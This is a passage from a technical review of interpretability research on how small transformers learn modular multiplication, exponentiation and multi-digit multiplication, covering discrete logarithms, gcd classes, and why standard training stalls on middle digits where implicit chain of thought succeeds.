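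A direct fit of the cosine formula to the logits would also help. In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) ran such a fit on a nearly identical transformer with the composite modulus 165. They found that similar waves explained 71% to 99% of the variance in the logits, depending on the type of answer, but they too describe their evidence as only correlational.

The best interventional evidence comes from *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (Yildirim, 2026), which modified a transformer by rescaling its hidden state to length 1 throughout the network, so that only the direction could carry information. Yildirim trained this version on multiplication modulo 113 with ten random seeds, then kept only the five strongest frequencies in the logits. Accuracy stayed above 99.75% for every seed. If the numbers were in their usual order and the spectrum were flat,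 five frequencies would hold less than a tenth of the energy, so the result is hard to explain unless the numbers were in log order. The paper describes the method for addition but doesn't state the ordering used for multiplication.

The same experiments offer some indirect support for the idea that networks multiply by adding angles. Fixing the length of the hidden state should help a network that computes with angles. On multiplication, Yildirim's modified networks without weight decay reached 95% test accuracy after 2,200 epochs on average, compared with 28,220 for a transformer with a standard form of normalization. The constraint had a similar effect on addition, as expected if networks do both by adding angles. On the task of combining rearrangements of five objects, where the order of the two inputs matters and a single circle can't represent the operation, none of the ten modified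 networks generalized within 100,000 epochs, while eight of the ten standard ones did.

In follow-up runs, Nguyen found sparse spectra in log order for ten primes from 59 to 113, with four to seven key frequencies each. That range includes both of the extra moduli where Furuta and colleagues had seen flat spectra in the usual order. Furuta and colleagues also included 0 and left out position encodings, unlike Nguyen, but the order of the numbers is by far the simplest explanation for the disagreement.

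Nguyen also repeated the run modulo 113 with different random seeds. The key frequencies changed, and the Gini coefficient ranged from 0.45 to 0.61. Nguyen calls the mechanism universal but reports it in only about 80% of seeds. Nguyen doesn't say how many seeds were tried, so this could mean four runs out of five. The paper also doesn't describe the runs without the mechanism. They may have failed to generalize within 40,000 epochs, which would barely weaken the theory, or they may have solved the task some other way, which would be much more interesting.

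Doshi and colleagues had already found the right order and the periodic neurons, contrary to what Nguyen writes about earlier work. Nguyen's new findings are that the same pattern appears in a transformer with ReLU neurons and that the whole network relies on only a few frequencies.

### Raising numbers to a power

Logarithms also simplify modular exponentiation, which is computing the remainder of aᵇ. For a prime p and a nonzero a, log(aᵇ) = b · log a modulo p − 1. Modulo 7, for instance, the logarithm of 5 to base 3 is 5, so the logarithm of 5⁴ is 4 · 5 = 20, which is 2 modulo 6. The number with logarithm 2 is 3² = 9, which is 2 modulo 7, and this matches 5⁴ = 625 = 89 · 7 + 2. Logarithms thus turn exponentiation into a multiplication modulo p − 1, which a network would still have to carry out.

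Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025), in *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, studied a harder version in which the modulus changes from problem to problem. Their four-layer encoder-decoder transformer received a base and an exponent of up to a million and a modulus of up to 100, all written as digits in base 1000. The model got 13% of the test problems right when they drew bases and exponents uniformly for training, and 80% when they drew small numbers more often.

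The model learned related moduli together. Between epochs 1,725 and 1,750, accuracy rose from 20% to 100% for the moduli 23, 46, 69 and 92, which are the multiples of 23 up to 100. This may be because the remainder modulo 46 follows from the remainder modulo 23 and whether the number is odd or even, so a model that can already find remainders modulo 23 has little left to learn for 46. Multiples of 31, 39 and 47 showed a similar effect.

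Africa and colleagues looked for a matching structure in the embeddings by coloring two-dimensional projections according to parity, smallest prime factor, primitive roots and several other properties. They saw no clear groups after the jump in accuracy. This is weak evidence against discrete logarithms, because a number's logarithm depends on the modulus, so no single circular arrangement would work for all moduli.

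Using activation patching, they also found that the attention heads in the last decoder layer, a quarter of the heads they considered, were enough to match the full model's accuracy. But they ran this test on ordinary exponentiation, with problems where aᵇ is smaller than the modulus, so no reduction is needed. Because the modulus is at most 100, only 15 combinations of base and exponent qualify, from 2² to 9², excluding those that use 0 or 1. A model could memorize those, so the experiment is weak evidence of how it handles remainders.

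Nguyen mentions a preliminary result in which a two-layer transformer reached 100% accuracy on aᵇ modulo 41. Nguyen believes this is the first transformer to learn the operation perfectly, but gives no training details and has not yet worked out the mechanism. Taking discrete logarithms turns the task into multiplication modulo 40. The network can't simply take logarithms again, because 40 isn't prime and only 16 of the 40 residues have an inverse.

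## What networks learn when some numbers have no inverse

The inverse of a number is the number that multiplies with it to give 1. Modulo a prime, every number except 0 has an inverse, and multiplying by it undoes the original multiplication. Modulo a composite number, some multiplications by nonzero numbers can't be undone. For example, 4·3 = 12, 9·3 = 27 and 14·3 = 42 are all equal to 12 modulo 15, so 3 has no inverse. 3 is also a zero divisor, which means that its product with some nonzero number, here 5 or 10, is 0.

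A discrete logarithm can't describe multiplication by a number that has no inverse. Modulo 15, for example, 3 × 4 and 3 × 14 both equal 12. If 3 had a logarithm, log 4 + log 3 and log 14 + log 3 would both equal log 12, so 4 and 14 would have the same logarithm and the network couldn't tell them apart. On a circle, multiplying by 3 would have to be a rotation, and a rotation never moves two points to the same place. Modulo a prime, only 0 has no inverse. Modulo 165, the main modulus that Chen and colleagues studied, 85 of the 165 numbers have no inverse.

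Even the numbers with inverses may need more than one logarithm. Modulo 15, these numbers are 1, 2, 4, 7, 8, 11, 13 and 14. The fourth power of each is 1, so the powers of any one number include at most four of the eight. But each is a power of 2 times either 1 or 14; for example, 7 ≡ 8·14. Two exponents, one modulo 4 and one modulo 2, can therefore replace the single logarithm, with a cycle for each exponent in place of the one circle.

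### Groups inside the multiplication table

A gcd class is the set of numbers that share the same greatest common divisor with the modulus. Modulo 6 there are four:

| gcd with 6 | Numbers | Identity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2, 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |

Each of these classes is a group under multiplication. Products stay inside the class, one member is an identity that leaves the others unchanged, and every member has an inverse relative to that identity. In the class {2, 4}, the identity is 4, because 4·2 = 8 ≡ 2 (mod 6) and 4·4 = 16 ≡ 4 (mod 6). The number 2 is its own inverse, since 2·2 = 4.

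The number 12 has no ordinary inverse modulo 15, but it has one within its class, {3, 6, 9, 12}. The identity of this class is 6, and 12·3 = 36 ≡ 6 (mod 15), so the local inverse of 12 is 3. The class also has its own discrete logarithm, because the successive powers of 3 are 3, 9, 12 and 6, which covers every member.

This works because all four numbers are multiples of 3, so only their remainders modulo 5 distinguish them. Those remainders are 3, 1, 4 and 2, which multiply as usual modulo 5. In general, when the class with gcd d is a group, it has the same multiplication structure as the numbers that have an inverse modulo n/d. *Regular integers modulo n* (2007) gives the size of each class as φ(n/d), where φ counts the numbers up to n/d that share no factor with it other than 1.

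Local inverses come from number theory rather than neural network research. *A Generalization of Euler's Criterion to Composite Moduli* (2015) defines them as powers. For example, modulo 15, 12⁴ equals 6, which acts as the identity for 12, so the local inverse of 12 is 12³, which equals 3.

*On Composite Moduli from the Viewpoint of Idempotent Numbers* (2016) proves that every class is a group only if the modulus is square-free, meaning that no prime divides it twice. The modulus 12 = 2·2·3 is not square-free, and its class with gcd 2, {2, 10}, is not a group. The product 2·2 = 4 has gcd 4 with 12, so it falls outside the class, and no further multiplication brings it back. In general, the class with gcd d modulo n is a group exactly when d and n/d share no factor greater than 1, a result that Dohmen (2023), in *On the Number of Regular Elements in ℤₙ*, credits to Morgado. Modulo 12, the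 classes with gcd 2 and gcd 6 fail this condition and the other four meet it.

### Scoring candidates with inverses

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a method by which a network could learn the operation of any finite group. It relies on a representation, which assigns a matrix ρ(a) to every member a so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The method has three steps:

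1. The embedding turns a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The MLP multiplies them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. The unembedding holds ρ(c⁻¹) for every candidate c, and the candidate's score is the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), the sum of its diagonal entries.

The product in step 3 equals ρ(abc⁻¹). When c is the right answer, abc⁻¹ is the identity of the group. Its matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its trace is d, the number of rows. No other member can score higher, because the trace is the sum of d eigenvalues, and in a finite group these all have magnitude 1.

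Mathematicians call this trace the character of the representation. For addition modulo 113, the matrices are rotations of the plane and the trace is 2cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), so the rotation method that Nanda and colleagues found is a special case. Multiplication modulo a prime is also a special case, with discrete logarithms in place of the numbers.

Chughtai and colleagues tested the method mainly on the 120 rearrangements of five objects, where the order of the two inputs matters. Their network had 128 ReLU units and no attention. Two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the logits. One uses 4×4 matrices, and the other records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. When they removed the 4×4 matrix of the product from the hidden layer, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the loss of about 4.8 from guessing.

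Other researchers disagree about what these networks compute. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) describes the same kind of experiment but reports no evidence of matrix multiplication, apart from the signs. Instead, it reports neurons that are nearly constant on cosets, which are shifted copies of a smaller group inside the large one, such as the set of all rearrangements that move the first object to third place. The paper proposes that the network counts how many of these sets contain both ab and the candidate c, and proves that this count also correlates with the characters. Logits that match the characters could therefore come from more than one mechanism.

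In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both accounts describe real properties of the neurons but leave out how the neurons combine. Chughtai and colleagues had treated the ReLU step as a black box. Wu and colleagues explained that step and used their explanation to prove lower bounds on accuracy, which reached at least 95% for 45 of their 100 networks. They also repeated the interventions from the coset experiments on a network that the coset account can't fit, and the results still seemed to support that account, so an intervention can refute an explanation more easily than it can confirm one.

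The method of Chughtai and colleagues needs an inverse for every candidate answer, so it cannot score 12 modulo 15. They suggested studying multiplication tables without inverses. Representation theory covers such tables, at least when they are finite and have an identity element, although Chughtai and colleagues wrote that it has no equivalent for them. Chen and colleagues rely on a classical theorem that the basic representations of such a table come from the groups inside it. For a square-free modulus, these groups are the gcd classes.

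Chen and colleagues propose that the network first finds the gcd class of the answer and then scores the candidates in that class by their local inverses:

score(c) ∝ χ(a·b·c♯)

Here χ is a character of the class and c♯ is the inverse of c within it. For 4·3 modulo 15, the answer must be in {3, 6, 9, 12}. The inverse of 12 in this class is 3, and 4·3·3 = 36, which reduces to the identity, 6. In a character that places the four numbers a quarter turn apart on a circle, 12 gets the highest score, 6 and 9 score in the middle, and 3, which is opposite 12, gets the lowest.

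The number 4 isn't in this class, but multiplying it by the identity 6 gives its counterpart there, which is 9, since 4·6 = 24 ≡ 9 (mod 15). The number 14 has the same counterpart, because 14·6 = 84 ≡ 9 (mod 15). The two merge because they differ only in their remainders modulo 3, which no longer matter after multiplication by a multiple of 3.

### A transformer that multiplies modulo 165

Chen and colleagues trained their one-layer transformer on 30% of the 27,225 pairs modulo 165, which include those with 0. It grokked, like the networks with a prime modulus. Since 165 = 3·5·11, there are eight gcd classes:

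| gcd with 165 | Size | Identity | Key frequencies | Embedding energy in them | Logit variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 1 | 8 of 79 | 97.0% | 71.2% |
| 3 | 40 | 111 | 7 of 39 | 96.8% | 76.5% |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 5 of 19 | 95.0% | 86.9% |
| 11 | 8 | 121 | 4 of 7 | 99.1% | 86.8% |
| 15 | 10 | 45 | 4 of 9 | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| 33 | 4 | 66 | – | – | 80.2% |
| 55 | 2 | 55 | – | – | 99.4% |
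| 165 | 1 | 0 | – | – | – |

As with a prime modulus, the embedding's structure is visible only when the numbers are in the right order. Chen and colleagues grouped the numbers by class, sorted each class by its exponents, and took a Fourier transform along each exponent. In the class with gcd 1, which needs three exponents, 8 of the 79 frequencies held 97% of the energy. Both counts treat a frequency and its mirror image as separate, but the two always have equal energy when the weights are real numbers, so the eight could be as few as four distinct waves. Nguyen found about as many modulo 113.

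The classes also seem to share their waves. A number modulo 165 is determined by its remainders modulo 3, 5 and 11, and the nonzero remainders form cycles of length 2, 4 and 10. The classes with gcd 3 and gcd 5 both use the cycle of length 10. Chen and colleagues show one neuron in detail, and in it both classes have the same frequencies along that cycle. They suggest that the network learns waves for each prime and reuses them across the classes.

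If so, the network may not need to find the gcd class at all. It could work out the answer modulo 3, 5 and 11 separately, treat a remainder of 0 as a special case each time, and add up the scores for each candidate answer. Only the right candidate matches all three remainders. Such a network would still show patterns that follow the gcd classes, because a number's class records which of its remainders are 0. Disrupting the waves that the network uses for the modulo-11 part of a product with gcd 3 could help test this. If the network handles each prime separately, accuracy should also fall for products with gcd 1 and gcd 5, but it should not if each class has its own mechanism.

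Each class also occupies only a few directions of the 128-dimensional embedding, fewer than random sets of numbers of the same size do. Across ten random seeds, an average of about ten directions explained 95% of the variance in the full embedding. But the average was about the same (9.6) for the prime modulus 113, where every number except 0 is in the gcd 1 class, so a compact embedding isn't by itself evidence of gcd classes.

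#### Attention and the hidden layer

Attention head 0 appears to respond to the classes. Chen and colleagues plotted the weight that this head gives to a at the equals sign for every pair of inputs, with both inputs sorted by class. The plot shows blocks whose edges match the class boundaries. The other three heads show finer patterns within the blocks.

The output of head 0 is close to low-rank, so it adds information to the residual stream in only a few directions. Of 32 possible directions, 4 account for 95% of the variance in the matrix that produces the output, and 8 account for more than 99.9%. The number of directions in each class's embedding that line up well with these is roughly the class's number of key frequencies, such as eight for gcd 1 and seven for gcd 3. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the head routes information into a subspace for the class of the answer.

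The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. The head applies the same matrix to every input, so the matrix can't select a different subspace for each class. Only the attention weights change, and they set how much a and b each contribute to the head's output. The match for gcd 1 is also unsurprising, since a matrix with about eight effective directions can't line up with many more than eight.

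Attention isn't necessary for the task either. Chen and colleagues trained a network without it, whose MLP receives the embeddings of a and b side by side. This network did equally well and generalized sooner, so if routing by class is essential, an MLP can evidently do it alone.

The MLP also has to combine the two numbers, and Chen and colleagues explain this step least. Their plots of individual neurons show blocks for the classes, with stripes or checkerboards inside them, so the class structure persists in the hidden layer. They leave reconstructing what the neurons compute to future work, so their explanation still contains the black box that Wu and colleagues criticized in the original group method.

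#### How well the characters fit the logits

For the last column of the table, Chen and colleagues predicted the logits from the class characters at the key frequencies and compared the predictions with the real logits. The comparison covers only candidates in the correct class. For a product with gcd 3, for example, it includes the 40 candidates with gcd 3 and leaves out the other 125. It therefore tests the second half of the proposal, how the network scores candidates within the correct class, but not how it rules out the other classes.

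The highest figure, 99.4%, is the least informative because the class with gcd 55 has only two members, 55 and 110. Its one useful character is +1 for the right answer and −1 for the wrong one, so any network that prefers the right answer by about the same margin every time would fit almost perfectly, whatever its mechanism.

The lowest figure, 71.2%, is for the class with gcd 1, where every number has an ordinary inverse and the original group method should apply unchanged. In eight transformers that Chughtai and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113 and 118, the characters explained 95.2% to 98.6% of the logit variance, even though that fit included all candidates. Zero divisors can't directly cause the poorer fit, since these products don't involve any. One difference is that this class has three cycles instead of one. Chen and colleagues suggest that distorted waves or class-specific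 corrections make up the rest, but they haven't identified them.

The lack of causal tests matters here because of the dispute over rearrangements. The larger classes modulo 165 contain many smaller groups, so a mechanism based on cosets could also produce logits that correlate with the characters. Most of the detailed results come from a single seed. The class structure is unlikely to be an accident of that run, though, because plots for selected other seeds and for the moduli 113, 143 and 154 show similar block patterns with different key frequencies.

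All four moduli are square-free, as are about 61% of whole numbers. When a modulus is not square-free, some classes have no identity or inverses, so the scoring rule can't be applied to them. Nguyen's exponentiation network would have to work modulo 40 if it used logarithms, and only 25 of the 40 numbers are in classes that form groups.

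## Why standard training stalls on the middle digits

Small transformers usually learn modular multiplication if they train for long enough, even when some of the numbers have no inverse. They do much worse at multi-digit multiplication. With standard training, which uses only questions and final answers, Bai and colleagues' 4×4 network got about 1% of the products right, although it had twice as many layers as the modular networks.

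Bai and colleagues chose 4×4-digit multiplication because it was the simplest problem on which standard training failed and implicit chain of thought succeeded. Implicit chain of thought starts training with written intermediate steps and gradually removes them. The smallest network it worked on had two layers and four attention heads, so they used the same size for the standard run. They started from random weights and wrote all numbers with the units digit first. Accuracy stopped improving after 13 passes through the training data and was no better after 60. A network with 12 layers and eight heads reached the same accuracy, with about 1% of the products and 80% of the digits right.

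### What the digit accuracy counts

The two-layer network's digit accuracy of 81% is suspiciously high next to its exact-match accuracy of 1%. Bai and colleagues don't say which tokens the 81% covers. Their data format comes from earlier work on implicit chain of thought. In the code for *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (Deng, Prasad and colleagues, 2023), the network predicts a marker that announces the answer, the answer digits and a token that ends the text. The marker and the end token are the same in every example, so any trained network gets them right. If the 81% covers all ten tokens, the network gets an average of 6.1 of the eight digits right, and its true digit accuracy would be about 76%.

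The exact-match accuracy suggests that something like this happened. If the 81% covers only the eight digits, every position does at least as well as random guessing (10%), and errors at different positions are independent, then at least 3.8% of the answers must be completely right. (The minimum occurs when six positions are always right, one is right 38% of the time and one 10%.) With a digit accuracy of 76%, the minimum falls to 0.9%, which fits the reported figure. Errors at different positions may not be independent, so this isn't proof, but the 81% probably overstates how well the network does.

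### Learning from both ends

Bai and colleagues tracked the loss and the size of the gradient separately for each answer digit. The network learned the two lowest digits and the highest digit almost immediately, and the hundreds digit some time later. After that, only the four remaining digits produced gradients, but their losses stayed flat. The 12-layer network showed the same pattern.

The number of partial products and the size of the carries explain much of this:

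| Column k | Partial products in the column | Partial products up to and including it | Largest carry in | Does the network learn the digit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | early |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 | early |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 17 | later |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 26 | never |
| 4 | 3 | 13 | 35 | never |
| 5 | 2 | 15 | 27 | never |
| 6 | 1 | 16 | 18 | never |
| 7 | 0 | 16 | 9 | early |

The tens digit depends on only three partial products, while the thousands digit depends on ten. The millions digit (column 6) has just one partial product of its own, but it also depends on a carry of up to 18 from the columns below.

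The highest digit is easy to predict, even though it depends on all sixteen partial products, because the network already has the digit before it. During training, the network receives the correct earlier digits as input, regardless of its own predictions. In 8331 × 5015, the millions column has the partial product 8·5 = 40 and a carry of at most 18, so its running sum is between 40 and 58. The millions digit is 1, so the sum must be 41 or 51. The leading digits of the two factors show that the product is a little over 40 million, so the sum is 41 and the highest digit is 4.

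A network can work out the lowest digits from a few exact products and the highest digit from the rough size of the answer, but neither method is enough for the middle digits.

Bai and colleagues also changed one input digit at a time and measured how much the scores for each answer digit moved. In the standard network, the middle answer digits didn't respond properly to the lower input digits they depend on. A linear probe for the running sum also had a much larger error on this network than on the one that succeeded.

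In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained a six-layer transformer with 10.6 million parameters on an easier task, multiplying numbers of up to 40 digits by a single digit. The network learned the units digit early and the other digits from the highest down. Each column in this task has at most one partial product, so learning from both ends doesn't require columns with several partial products.

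According to Zhao and colleagues, a network first learns simple correlations between input and output digits, and this makes other patterns learnable. They tested this by intervention only on addition. When a network adds four three-digit numbers, the thousands digit of the answer is the only one that correlates with any single input digit. When they randomized that digit in the training answers, the network failed to learn the lower digits even after hundreds of thousands of training steps. It also failed when they kept the answers correct but removed the loss on the thousands digit. Nobody seems to have tried the equivalent on 4×4 products, for example by removing the loss on the highest digit.

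### Why partial progress barely helps

The thousands digit needs four partial products and a carry, and getting only some of the products right hardly helps. Suppose that the network already knows the carry and that every input digit from 0 to 9 is equally likely. The best possible accuracy then depends on how many of the four products it knows:

| Products known | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
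| Best possible accuracy | 10.7% | 11.6% | 14.5% | 27% | 100% |

Accuracy starts slightly above 10% because a product of two random digits ends in 0 more often than in any other digit. The first product adds less than one percentage point, while the last adds 73. Gradient descent makes small changes that each lower the loss, so it gets little guidance until most of the mechanism is in place. For the tens digit, which has two products, the first raises the best possible accuracy from 14.5% to 27%, a much stronger signal.

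Measurements on a one-layer transformer fit this calculation. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, trained one on 5×5 products and tested it on a million new problems. It got none of the products right. Its accuracy on each digit was:

| Digit, from the units up | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 32.6% | 12.3% | 10.5% | 9.5% | 9.9% | 10.5% | 13.4% | 39.9% | 91.3% |

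A network that had no information about the products in a column could reach at most 14.5% accuracy on the tens digit, 11.6% on the hundreds and 10.7% on the thousands. So the trained network had learned something about the tens, very little about the hundreds and apparently nothing about the thousands.

### The network can represent the solution

Bai and colleagues' comparison shows that two layers are enough for 4×4 products. The same architecture got every test problem right after training with implicit chain of thought. By the end of that training, the examples contained only questions and answers, as in standard training, and the network stayed accurate without the written steps. Standard training doesn't reach weights that solve the problem from a random start.

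*Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?*, a University of Chicago news article about the study, attributes the failure to the lack of "an architecture that lets it store and retrieve intermediate information". That can't be right, because the successful network has the same architecture. The article also claims that no amount of training or scale would help, which goes well beyond tests with 60 epochs and 12 layers.

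Carries seem to require one step per column, but a network can calculate each of them directly. It adds up all the lower columns at their proper place values, subtracts the part of the answer it has already written, and divides:

rₖ₋₁ = (s₀ + 10·s₁ + … + 10ᵏ⁻¹·sₖ₋₁ − Wₖ) / 10ᵏ

Here Wₖ is the number formed by the k digits written so far. In 8331 × 5015, the four lowest column sums are 5, 16, 18 and 48, which give 5 + 160 + 1,800 + 48,000 = 49,965. Subtracting W₄ = 9,965 leaves 40,000, so the carry into the next column is 4. The carry is always a whole number, so a network that only approximates it can still round to the right value.

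Complexity theory extends this idea to numbers of any length. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with input length. The gates can compare the number of active inputs with a threshold. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't compute anything outside TC⁰ if its numerical precision grows only logarithmically with input length. Integer multiplication is in TC⁰, so this limit doesn't rule out multiplication in a single pass.

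Multiplication being in the class doesn't guarantee that a transformer of reasonable size can do it. Numerical precision also matters. *How Numerical Precision Affects Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (Feng et al., 2024) shows that if the network's internal numbers have a fixed number of bits, its size must grow faster than any polynomial as the factors get longer. If the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the factors' length, a fixed number of layers and a moderate width are enough.

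These theorems describe how the required size grows with length, so they don't determine what happens at four digits. They also don't address whether training finds the right weights.

*Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) makes a related argument about failures on numbers longer than those in training. It concludes that these failures don't come from a lack of expressive power, because transformers can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs. But the theorem it uses allows as many layers as the function needs, so the evidence that two layers are enough for 4×4 products comes from the successful network.

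### Rival explanations and their predictions

Researchers have offered several reasons why training fails, and these make different predictions:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Too few layers | Deeper networks learn the middle digits |
| Too little data | The network fits its training problems but fails on new ones |
| Rare carries | Errors are concentrated in problems with unusual carries |
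| Unsuitable digit order | Writing the units digit first solves the problem |
| Poor local optimum | The same network succeeds with a better start or better guidance |

**Depth.** Bai and colleagues' 12-layer network failed, but Qiu and colleagues reported large gains from depth on 5×5 products, which should be harder:

| Layers | Highest digit first | Units digit first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
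| 2 | 0.0% | 33.6% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 97.4% |
| 8 | 64.9% | 99.6% |
| 12 | 79.1% | 99.9% |

The conflict may come from the training problems. Qiu and colleagues also tried adding easy examples, in which only one digit of the second number varies and the others are all 0. In a separate comparison, they reported the effect of each change:

| Changes to the one-layer baseline | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|
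| none | 0.0% |
| units digit first | 0.0% |
| more easy examples | 0.0% |
| more layers | 1.6% |
| more layers, units digit first | 8.7% |
| more layers, more easy examples | 64.9% |
| all three | 99.9% |

Without the extra easy examples, a deeper network with the units digit first got only 8.7% right, much closer to Bai and colleagues' result. The depth table also lists the 64.9% and 99.9% figures, for 8 and 12 layers. The networks in that table probably trained with easy examples too, although Qiu and colleagues don't mention it there.

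In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) report 79.1% accuracy with more layers alone and 99.9% with more layers and the units digit first. These figures match the 12-layer results from 2024, but they don't mention easy examples. If the networks were trained without them, the results contradict both the 2024 comparison and the findings of Bai and colleagues. It seems more likely that Qiu, Li and colleagues reused the 2024 results without fully describing the training data.

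Easy examples would help because they let a network learn single products without having to get several right at once. If the second number is 00700, for example, every column contains at most one partial product. Such problems are rare in ordinary data. About 2 in 1,000 random pairs of four-digit numbers include a factor like 7000, which would be roughly 160 of Bai and colleagues' 80,800 problems. Too many easy examples also hurt accuracy in the 2024 experiments, because the network saw too few hard ones.

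The 99.9% accuracy that Qiu and colleagues reported in 2024 still needs replication. They describe 2,000 training iterations of 64 problems each. If an iteration is one update, their network learned 5×5 multiplication from 128,000 problems, while Bai and colleagues' two-layer network failed to learn 4×4 multiplication from 4.8 million examples, counting repeats.

Bai and colleagues cite a much larger model as further evidence that scale doesn't solve the problem. *GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator* (Yang and colleagues, 2023) trained a model with two billion parameters, and Bai and colleagues report that its accuracy levelled off at 95%, which is far above 1%. Qiu and colleagues also say the model learned to calculate step by step, so it isn't a clear example of standard training.

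A simple shortage of data is unlikely to explain the stall, because Bai and colleagues' network failed even on the problems it was trained on. The same 80,800 problems were enough for implicit chain of thought, though the written steps gave that network much more information per problem. More problems might still make the search for a solution easier. The training file that Deng and colleagues published for 4×4 products contains about 808,000 problems, judging by its size, and Bai and colleagues don't report a standard run on that many.

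Qiu and colleagues first studied five-digit numbers multiplied by one digit, where carries are the main difficulty. A one-layer network with three attention heads got 89.8% right when it wrote the highest digit first and 99.3% when it wrote the units digit first. It learned products without carries first, then how to produce and use carries, and finally chains in which one carry causes another.

A network that writes the highest digit first, as in 47134 × 9 = 424206, must anticipate a long chain of carries. Its three attention heads attend to only three neighboring digits, which isn't always enough. If it writes the units digit first, it can use the digits it has already written. In their 2026 paper, Qiu and colleagues removed one head at a time by replacing its output with an average value. Removing one of the heads raised the loss on simple products from almost zero to 5.55, while removing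 either of the others raised it to 0.63 at most. Two further tests linked the other two heads to producing carries and to carry chains.

So a small network can handle carries. To see what goes wrong with longer factors, the 2024 paper used second factors such as 70003, where only the first and last digits vary. Multiplying by the 3 fills the six lowest places of the answer and multiplying by the 7 fills the six highest, so the two products overlap in two places. A one-layer network that wrote the highest digit first scored 28.6% and 40.2% in those two places, at least 96% in the four below, and at least 85% in the four above. The lower places also involve carries, so the main obstacle, at least for one layer, is adding products from different digits.

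Rare carries could still cause some of the remaining errors. In a 4×4 problem, the carry into column 4 can reach 35 but averages about 9, so the training data contains few examples of the largest carries. But rare carries can't explain why Bai and colleagues' network fails on 99% of ordinary problems.

Writing the units digit first isn't enough on its own. Bai and colleagues already used that order, and it didn't help Qiu and colleagues' one-layer network with products of two five-digit numbers. When that network wrote out the product of the first number with each digit of the second before answering, its accuracy reached 80.2%, and 99.6% when it also wrote the final answer units digit first. Digit order can evidently help a network that has some way of handling the partial products.

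Bai and colleagues conclude that standard training gets stuck in a local optimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss. As evidence, they show that the same two-layer network reaches 99% accuracy when an extra loss teaches it the running sum. Easy examples may help in a similar way.

The flat losses could also mean that the network is on a plateau, where progress is very slow but hasn't stopped. The calculation for the thousands digit suggests a plateau, because learning the first product barely improves the best possible accuracy. The remaining gradients don't show whether progress has stopped, because gradients from different problems can be large and still cancel on average.

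A longer run could help show whether standard training is permanently stuck on the middle digits or just extremely slow. Nguyen's modular network processed 34 to 53 million training examples, counting repeats, before and during its sudden improvement, about ten times as many as in Bai and colleagues' 60-epoch run. However, the tasks are too different to predict a similar jump on 4×4 products.

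## Inside a model that learned multiplication from a removed chain of thought

The two-layer network that solved 4×4 problems has the same architecture as the one that failed, so comparing them should show what a network fails to learn under standard training. To find out, Bai and colleagues reverse-engineered part of the successful network.

### Two ways to take the steps away

A chain of thought is the working that a language model writes out before it answers. Training on these written steps makes multiplication much easier to learn. GPT-2 Small, a pretrained language model with 12 layers, reaches about 100% accuracy on every size from 4×4 to 9×9 digits when it trains this way. But the steps for a 9×9 problem take up 246 tokens, and the model is about 11 times slower when it writes them than when it answers directly.

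Implicit chain of thought keeps the steps during training and drops them from the output. Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, introduced the idea with three networks:

1. A teacher learns to write the steps and the answer. As it writes, every layer produces a hidden state at every token, which gives a grid of states. The method keeps one state per layer along the diagonal, from the lowest layer at the start of the steps to the highest layer near the end.
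2. A student receives the question and these states and learns to give the answer without writing any steps.
3. An emulator learns to predict the same states from the question alone. It then replaces the teacher, and the emulator and student train together on questions and answers.

Accuracy depends heavily on which states are used. On 4×4 problems, the diagonal gave 100% validation accuracy, while the first token's states across all layers gave 29.9%, about the same as standard training. The first token is only a separator, so its states can't contain anything from the written steps.

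Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, managed with a single network. It starts with the full steps and then loses tokens from the beginning of the chain until only the question and answer are left. For 12 × 34, with all digits reversed, the steps are 84 + 063, meaning 48 + 360. The first token to go is the 8, then the 4, then the plus sign. This simpler method also worked better:

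| Model and training | 4×4 | 5×5 | 7×7 | 9×9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, standard | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Small, emulated states (2023) | 97% | 10% | – | – |
| GPT-2 Small, gradual removal (2024) | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-2 Medium, standard | 76% | 2% | – | – |
| GPT-2 Medium, emulated states (2023) | 96% | 96% | – | – |

In 2023, Deng and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 Small might have too few layers for 5×5 multiplication, since GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, did far better. The 2024 result rules out that explanation. The limit may instead have been the 2023 method, which passes on only one state per layer, so GPT-2 Small had just 12 states to replace about 75 chain-of-thought tokens.

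Standard training also did better here than the 1% Bai and colleagues got on 4×4 problems. The GPT-2 models were pretrained on ordinary text, and they trained on 808,000 problems instead of 80,800. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-2 Large got only 34%.

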